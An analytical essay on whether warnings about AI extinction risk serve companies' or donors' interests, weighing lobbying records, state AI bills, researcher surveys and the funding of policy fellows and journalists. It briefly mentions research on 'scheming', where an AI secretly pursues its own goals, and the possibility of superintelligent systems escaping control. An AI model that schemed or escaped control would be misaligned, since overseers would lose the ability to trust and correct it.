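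Investment data give the critics' claim little support. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute that growth to ChatGPT. Advertising is therefore a plausible side benefit of the warnings, but there is little evidence that companies issue them for that reason.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

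AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, published one of the clearest versions of the distraction charge, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives faced with evidence that smoking was harmful decided to ask for more evidence. Other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do something new by talking freely about a future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

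Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. When the Commission was drafting it in 2021, its documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the Act. He also notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. He thinks they probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, without needing a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza.

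If warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms, those who hear the warnings should worry less about those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was higher to begin with.

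That is good evidence against the idea that one fear crowds out another in the reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited, because the researchers chose which headlines the participants read. Such an experiment would not detect an editor dropping a story about a biased hiring tool to make room for one about extinction.

Lawmakers' behaviour offers a partial check. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The AI Act passed in 2024 with a ban on social scoring and rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing, and worry about powerful models led to extra duties for the companies that make them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying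 the rules on high-risk uses, but this was more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and the Commission gave competitiveness and simpler rules as its reasons.

Kayser-Bril is right that the companies wanted lighter rules. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. But OpenAI made that case directly and did not need to bring up extinction. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to stop an AI system that pursues the wrong goals.

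### Rules that shut out rivals

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, made the best-known argument about regulatory capture in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers profited because it closed legal bars. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The bootleggers, who he thought usually win, are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a small cartel of AI companies from startups and open-source software.

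Evidence of someone's good character answers this charge less well than the other two, because the Baptists in the story are honest and the bootleggers profit anyway. Andreessen could also point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had told a US Senate committee three weeks earlier that a new agency should license the most capable AI models.

Andrew Ng made a similar accusation that October, in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, and that they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists used to argue for harmful laws. Hinton replied that his departure from Google did not fit the theory.

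In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who was then its head of policy, said he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it, and compared it to a mysterious creature. Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing. He said working with startups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company wanted a single federal standard. Amodei added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

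If Sacks were right, we would expect the labs to campaign for laws, and those laws to burden small companies. We can check this against three state bills. Two of them set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, which only the largest training runs exceed.

| Bill | Which developers it covers | Outcome | OpenAI's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those who spend over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or over $10 million adapting one | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
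| California's SB 53 | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed |
| New York's RAISE Act | In its amended form, large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Welcomed it on signing and asked for a federal law | Called an earlier version too broad, then welcomed it on signing and asked for a federal law |

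OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for licences in 2023, opposed the strictest of these bills a year later, as did Google and Meta. A bootlegger would have supported them. Anthropic comes closer to Sacks's description because it endorsed SB 53. But that law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, while a startup with $20 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Clark complained that it might put smaller companies at risk. Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that he had designed it to exempt them. Clark's objection would be strange from a company trying to use regulation to burden smaller rivals.

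Critics of SB 1047 had a better argument about its indirect effects. Most startups will never spend $100 million on training, but many build their products on open models released by larger companies. If the bill had deterred Meta from releasing such models, it would have hurt startups it didn't cover. Amendments reduced this risk, for instance by exempting copies outside the developer's control from the requirement that the developer be able to shut a model down. How much risk remained for open models is still disputed.

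Anthropic may also gain from SB 53 at the expense of its large competitors. It already published much of what the law requires, so complying costs it little, and less than it costs a less careful rival. A mild law can also make a harsher one less likely. These are real commercial interests, but they concern competition among large companies, and Andreessen and Sacks were talking about startups.

Warnings about AI could still have bad effects that nobody planned. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. That argument could be right even if everyone who gave a warning meant it.

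### Do people with no stake worry as much?

Alexander thinks all three charges are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies worry as much as those inside, that the leaders who now give warnings gave them before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

Alexander is not a neutral observer. He is a leading figure in the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Alexander cites as an independent witness, led that project. Karpf writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community. If so, some of the experts Alexander counts as independent of the companies may not have reached their views independently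 of one another.

The main evidence for his first reason, though, is a 2024 survey that doesn't depend on that community. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander says most of them worked at universities and had no tie to a company. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

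In the summer of the same year, a University College London team surveyed AI researchers and got a very different result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs.

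The same person could contribute to both results. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI eventually destroys humanity and is nearly certain that criminals will use it next year. They would answer 10% if asked for the probability of extinction, but might well name criminals if asked for their greatest worry. The London question asks for a single worry, while AI Impacts asks about one danger regardless of what else worries the respondent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than half of the respondents also thought that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 3.4% may therefore omit researchers who think extinction is possible but worry more about something else, and the "over half" may include researchers who seldom think about extinction.

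The way the London team sorted the answers also lowered the headline figure of 3% for existential risk. They read 3,718 replies by hand and created separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories. That would put the whole group level with malicious use or a little above it, which is still a minority but well above 3%.

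A third format gives different results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who each chose their top three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. These percentages look high partly because each expert had three votes; random choices would have given each risk 12.5% on average.

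The AI Impacts question has a problem too, because it prompts respondents to think about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Critics in the same article noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders. The London team also has a point of view, and presents its result as a corrective to the attention to speculative risks in AI safety.

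AI Impacts recruited participants better than O'Donovan and colleagues did. In its 2023 survey, 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. It paid participants, and the invitation did not mention risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Their analysis included 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited. Self-selection can greatly affect results on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average estimate of 50.5% from the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered an adapted version of an AI Impacts question. The AI researchers' average in 2023 was 16.2%, with a median of 5%.

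AI Impacts also checked whether worried people had pushed up its numbers. Its *FAQ* reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. The result is a strong answer to the complaint that enthusiasts filled the survey. It also gives Dietterich some support, because someone who has hardly thought about the question and answers "5%" may mean little more than "probably not".

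Testing Alexander's first reason requires only a comparison between people inside and outside companies, and the two surveys agree on that comparison. In AI Impacts' 2023 data, researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%. Karanam, who did most of the London coding, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. These results make it hard to believe that company money produced the worry.

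We can't learn about the executives who issue the warnings from these surveys, because "industry" covers anyone at a firm who publishes AI research, and few of those people help decide what a frontier lab says in public. Academics also gain if their subject is seen as important, though much less than a founder with shares.

Alexander's third reason works better against some of the charges than others. A company that wants lawmakers to leave its present products alone takes a large risk by telling them that its next product may kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues make this point about the distraction charge and expect such talk to bring more regulation now. But the bootlegger in Andreessen's story wants regulation, so it would make sense for him to frighten lawmakers. The best reply to that charge is in the text of the bills.

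### Amodei's essay and the uses of a sincere belief

Alexander supports his second reason with good documents. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, and a 62-page transcript of the conversation survives. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

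In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the leading companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted them to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and he has called for government regulation. He had favoured roughly this kind of cooperation between companies nine years earlier, when he had no company and no lead to protect, so he can't have invented the idea to help sell shares in 2026.

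Amodei could still have chosen the essay's timing and details to suit Anthropic. Trent says the word "frontier" in the essay "functions like a moat", since a slowdown agreed among the leading companies would tend to keep them ahead. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay within days, perhaps because the danger is real or perhaps because a truce would suit them all. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), the journalist Judd Legum called the proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, but notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share offering. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators, because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties.

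Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while Karpf and Legum accused it of offering too little. A critic who would take either a strong proposal or a weak one as proof of greed is not testing whether greed explains the company's behavior. Testing that requires working out in advance what a company would do if it cared only about money, then looking for cases where it did something else.

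A person's early fear of AI can't settle this question, because it doesn't determine what they do about it. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he suggested to Musk that, since people would almost certainly build it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. The fear came before the company and became a reason to start it. But OpenAI then had to raise money and hire researchers, and a frightening account of what AI would soon be able to do could help with both, even if the people giving it still believed it.

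Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes how the same reasoning works today. SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that people who think their lab is reckless should quit and warn the world. Scott Alexander opposes it and prefers that careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead over less careful ones to make it safer. Buterin replies that in practice this is the same plan that people who openly want to dominate would follow. Both groups think that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so both speed up. If he is right, people who sincerely fear AI can end up recommending exactly what a company's investors would have wanted anyway.

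The most useful evidence about motive therefore comes from decisions where safety and profit conflict. Some researchers have faced that choice and resigned, probably giving up valuable shares. Karpf thinks Amodei faced a similar choice in September 2026, when he kept to the plan for the share offering. His decision fits a sincere fear of catastrophe about as well as it fits greed, because someone who believes that careful labs have to stay ahead of careless ones also needs a great deal of money to do it.

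## Has donors' money decided what AI risk researchers conclude?

Many of the people who warn about AI have never owned shares in an AI company. Critics argue instead that a handful of donors paid to create the field, then paid for its staff in Washington and for some of the journalists who cover it, so agreement among all these people proves very little.

Critics seldom say whether they mean that researchers call AI dangerous because their grants depend on it, or only that donors fund people who already think so. If a fifth of computer scientists feared AI and a donor hired only from that fifth, everyone the donor hired would honestly say that AI is dangerous.

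### Staff and drafts in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow. Another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people on loan to the government. The fellows were placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

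Politico documented the placements and the money. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict tech companies now, but this was an inference. To support it, someone would have to find a bill that came out differently because of a fellow. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* comes closest to providing an example. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped. Many national security hawks want to keep such chips from China anyway, so the bill would be weak evidence even if the fellow had helped.

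The same article reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and mentions fellows who have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. But a fellow who works on AI policy and whose income comes from a foundation with firm views on it has a conflict of interest, regardless of how the fellow acts.

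That December, Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for the section that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests. RAND described its role as providing initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the story in a letter to RAND in September 2024. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before it came out. He also listed $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023, and the appointment of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

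This is a good case that RAND influenced the order. Cruz's explanation of why it did so is much weaker. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The reporting duties he complained about also applied to those companies.

Open Philanthropy's own grant record is more useful to a critic than anything in Cruz's letter. The foundation gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, explaining that it was "impressed with Matheny's past work" on technology and security. The record lists no finding or policy that the foundation wanted in return. The foundation openly selected a man whose views it knew and let him choose the projects.

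The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, as a White House official, brought in Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded, which Open Philanthropy then funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so donors were not paying him to make policy. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

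In November 2024 Cruz, again writing for the Senate Commerce Committee's Republicans, asked the Attorney General about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. This letter names no donor, so anyone who cites it as evidence about billionaires' money has probably confused it with the one to RAND. Cruz argued that the centre should have registered as a foreign agent because it had commented on US policy, spoken at a Senate forum, lobbied officials and was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He gave references for these activities and for the centre's mostly foreign leadership. But the law he quoted covers people whom a foreign principal directs or largely funds, and his only evidence of a link to the British government was the conference and some shared research. He also wrote that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing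 social policy", because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks made the broadest version of the charge in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He built on Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of groups, from which she had concluded that the movement is "a top down one". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

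China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely newspapers can criticise an industry the government favours. The poll doesn't separate the effect of donors from that of, say, losing a job or watching a child cheat on homework. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' main subject. That was a fair point in 2025, but it has weakened. By September 2026, a Politico poll had found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Both the donors and the chief executives who repeatedly announced this risk may have contributed to that concern.

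A smaller accusation that was easier to check appeared that same month, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic spread across social media. The researcher Parker Thayer looked at who had shared Coxon's thread in its first minutes and found people from organisations in the same funding networks as the AI firms, including Moskovitz's and Tallinn's networks. Thayer called this the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*), and Elon Musk agreed.

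If a well-connected researcher quit and his friends saw his post, the early sharing would also come from people who know one another. To show that the sharing was coordinated, Thayer would need a message asking people to share the post, or at least a comparison with how the same people treat other posts. The post's content is also a problem for his argument, because when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives, and both donors had invested in the company.

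### Journalists paid by the Tarbell Center

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC because the reporter was paid by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms and whose donors included the Future of Life Institute, a group mentioned in the story. The complaint apparently did not concern any error in the story. NBC added a disclosure.

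OpenAI was right about that. Readers of an article about a company's treatment of its critics would want to know that one of those critics had helped to fund the reporter's salary, and NBC should have told them at the start. But the funding is no reason to think OpenAI didn't send the threats.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a wider claim after reviewing the work of Tarbell's 2025 fellows. AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. But the paper's list also includes chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and the energy that data centres use. Those are mostly present harms that, according to other critics, the same donors are trying to distract everyone from. The review also has no comparison group. AI reporters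 whom Tarbell doesn't pay write about chatbots and deepfakes too, and without counting their stories we can't tell whether the fellows' coverage is unusual. Tani, who is uneasy about the arrangement, says that fellows have produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

Tarbell says it keeps a "strict firewall" and never directs coverage, and people at several of the newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Those arrangements address interference after a fellow arrives, but not who becomes a fellow. Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalism and knowledge of AI, not ideology, but it also advertises on effective altruism's main forum. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes the ideal candidate as someone "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", and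 lists driving engagement with "specific policy proposals" among the reasons to go into journalism. A person attracted by that notice is more likely than most reporters to be worried about AI already, and that worry could shape their coverage without any direction from Tarbell.

AI companies also pay for newsroom fellows. OpenAI and Microsoft each put $2.5 million in cash, plus computing credits, into a programme that gives American city newspapers an AI fellow for two years, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). These fellows help the papers use AI and do not report on it, so the conflict is less direct, but a newspaper whose tools are built on a company's products has some reason to stay on good terms with that company.

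### A survey attacked through its funder

The charge is easiest to test on a single piece of research. Critics told Scientific American that AI Impacts' effective altruist funders might have influenced how its 2023 survey framed the questions about extinction. They also objected to the survey's method for reasons unrelated to money.

One problem is that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of that ever happening, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. Their overall estimate should be 2%, but they would answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey never specified how extinction would happen, which makes it hard to know what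 anyone was estimating.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The omission probably raised the survey's estimates of risk, though perhaps not by much. If those conferences had supplied a tenth of the respondents and all of them had answered zero, the share who put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more would have dropped from 50% to 45%. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, which would leave the survey with too many junior researchers. It isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower the estimates.

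All of these would be flaws whoever had paid for the survey, and anyone could find them by reading the questionnaire. The funding might explain why they are there, but it isn't a further flaw, and it gives the researchers nothing to correct. By contrast, after critics said that earlier surveys had too few respondents, AI Impacts invited more people from more conferences. When Scientific American put the complaint about effective altruism to Katja Grace, who leads the research, she said, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something." She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

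The complaint about funding is partly fair when it concerns the choice of subject. Donors who fear extinction funded a group that wanted to ask about it, and this gave newspapers a figure to print. Grace argues that at least one survey should ask about extinction. That seems right, but a donor with other worries would have funded a different survey and produced different headlines, even if both teams did honest work.

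### How the field finds and keeps its people

Academics who study the field tend to describe donors' money more as influencing who enters it than as paying researchers for particular conclusions. The fullest account is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, some of them from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. They treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In the typical path they sketch, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and online forums, takes a job at a tech company to reduce AI risk, and spends the evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. The student's evidence, friends and career then all come from the same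 community.

Ahmed and colleagues give donors a large part in this, especially Bankman-Fried, whose grants in 2022 strengthened the community's organisations. They also note that the community kept going after his fund collapsed. If members had held their opinions only because of money, some should have changed their minds when his grants stopped, although other donors were still making grants and many members may have hoped for one. The study is an interpretation of how a community works, and it can't establish how many members would think differently with other funders, or whether they are wrong.

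People inside the field have made similar complaints, often more bluntly. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, first drafted in December 2022, warns that organisers who want recruits have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are solid, and that some recruits believe in the danger without having heard a strong counterargument. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so nonprofits turn to a small circle of donors, who also fund the main training programmes. One researcher who had recently been hiring told the magazine that it was easier to take someone he already knew.

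Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. Its writers take the risk seriously. The bias they describe comes from researchers' convictions and from overlapping groups of authors, so it would remain even if donors had no influence over grants.

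### Testing the replies

Defenders of the field often say that the donors gave money because they already believed in the danger. The dates support them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that "the catastrophe" of machine dominance came nearer as machines grew more capable. Yudkowsky founded his research institute before Facebook, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, existed. Money from Moskovitz or Tallinn therefore cannot have produced the argument. But this defence concedes the selection charge, which is that donors pay for what they already believe.

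Disagreement among grantees is evidence that donors' money has not decided what they conclude. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which drew on interviews with 17 experts, found the field more divided on important questions than outsiders might suppose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings) "misguided", and blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer repeated his criticism in an article about the field's dependence on a few donors, and disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

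Still, these disagreements are among people who think the danger deserves a career, so we can learn little from them about people who never entered the field. Someone who looked into the danger in 2015 and decided there was nothing to worry about would have chosen other work, and would be unlikely to appear in a set of interviews with AI safety experts.

The field can answer the selection charge by pointing to experts whom the donors don't pay. Few of the thousands of conference authors who answered AI Impacts can have depended on these grants, and half of the respondents still put the risk at 5% or more. They aren't fully independent, though, because people without grants still read books, newsletters and forecasts that donors paid for. One commenter in aog's Shortform found views on human-level AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread through social networks and popular writing more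 than through independent reasoning. The survey's flaws also weaken this evidence. Overall, the survey gives decent support to the view that the risk is worth taking seriously, but much less to the far higher estimates that some people in the field hold, or to the field's detailed stories about how things will go.

Defenders of AI risk research are right that its critics have funders too, but this settles very little. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, and Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks' Business Conflicts* covers his dispute with the New York Times over business conflicts that he denies having. This is a reason to check his claims as carefully as anyone else's, but it doesn't make a donor's choice of researchers any more balanced.

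The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that a few rich people can shape the whole discussion of dangers that may be decades away, because few organised interests care about them. Scholars who want to study such dangers will gravitate to these donors, he says, and avoid "speaking truth to money". He finds much of the resulting work absurd, but he wants foundations with other ideas to fund work on the same risks, rather than asking the current donors to stop.

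## Who gains when AI risk is dismissed?

Some of the best-known people who dismiss AI risk would probably lose money if governments took it seriously. Defenders of AI risk research often reply to critics that investors, chip makers and AI companies have far more money at stake in lightly regulated AI than any charity has in fear of it. Seth Baum's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) examined this idea before the debate involved much money.

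Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which people express to understand the question better, from politicised scepticism, which they express publicly for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. One statement can serve both purposes, and a politicised claim may still be true.

The pattern he had in mind comes from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Cigarette makers in the 1950s could delay regulation without proving that smoking was safe, as long as they persuaded officials and the public that scientists were still arguing about it. Oreskes and Conway traced this method from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, and found some of the same scientists involved each time.

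In 2018 Baum saw only hints of this in AI. Nobody was paying for big advertising campaigns, and the sceptics were mostly polite. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni quoted a comparison between Donald Trump and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, he apologised for it. But Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt had both played down the danger, and academics had a motive of their own. Grand predictions about AI had failed before, and a critical report in 1973 had led Britain to slash its research funding. Baum expected more politicised scepticism if regulation ever threatened AI profits. (He works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which depends on people taking such dangers seriously, so he has an interest here too.)

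### How well the tobacco comparison fits

AI resembles tobacco in that regulation could cut into large profits. Doubt may be easier to sustain about AI, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system would escape control. Baum noticed a further problem, that many of the people best able to judge AI's danger earn their living by building it, whereas the agronomists who grow tobacco were not the ones studying cancer.

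The comparison with cigarette makers fails because, as Kayser-Bril noticed, they denied the harm while several leading AI companies announce it. Baum's example of corporate denial is ExxonMobil, which cast doubt on climate science in its publicity while its own scientists confirmed it. Coxon says that staff at the AI labs express more fear in private than in public, but the heads of three labs had signed a public statement about extinction.

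The evidence is different too. The tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 were responding to research on a disease that was already killing their customers. A person who doubts that AI will wipe out humanity is disputing a forecast, and reasonable people can disagree about forecasts for a long time without a financial motive.

Baum also foresaw that an AI company might voice concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. A critic can therefore accuse a company of copying the tobacco industry if it denies the danger, and of greenwashing if it admits it. We can infer little about the company's motives from either the denial or the admission.

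The main characters in *Merchants of Doubt* were physicists who had made their names during the Cold War and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. They would probably have opposed such regulation even without a financial interest. The same may be true of some investors who now oppose AI regulation.

### What well-known sceptics have at stake

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026 and describes the chip maker Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion to AI safety this year. So the defenders are right about the size of the financial stakes, although some shares in these companies belong to people who warn about AI, including Anthropic's founders.

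Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run one of the largest venture capital investors in AI. David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, founded another venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes his investments in AI and cryptocurrency as extensive. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, owes nearly all of his fortune to its shares. Nvidia also has a specific interest because the US government limits which chips it can sell to China, partly out of fear of what advanced AI could do.

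All of these people have a reason to get the answer right, because they would also die if AI killed everyone. But an investor collects the profits from going fast and shares the danger with eight billion others. This gives even an investor trying to be honest a reason to discount a danger that looks small or distant.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is probably the most eminent scientist who thinks their fears about AI are misplaced. He worked for Meta from 2013 until late 2025, then left to found a company that is trying to build AI on different principles from today's language models. Both jobs gave him a conflict of interest. However, he had long argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, which was awkward for Meta while it was spending billions on them and is now a selling point for his own company. His opinion hardly changed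 when his financial interest changed a good deal, which is some evidence that the money didn't produce it.

### Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action

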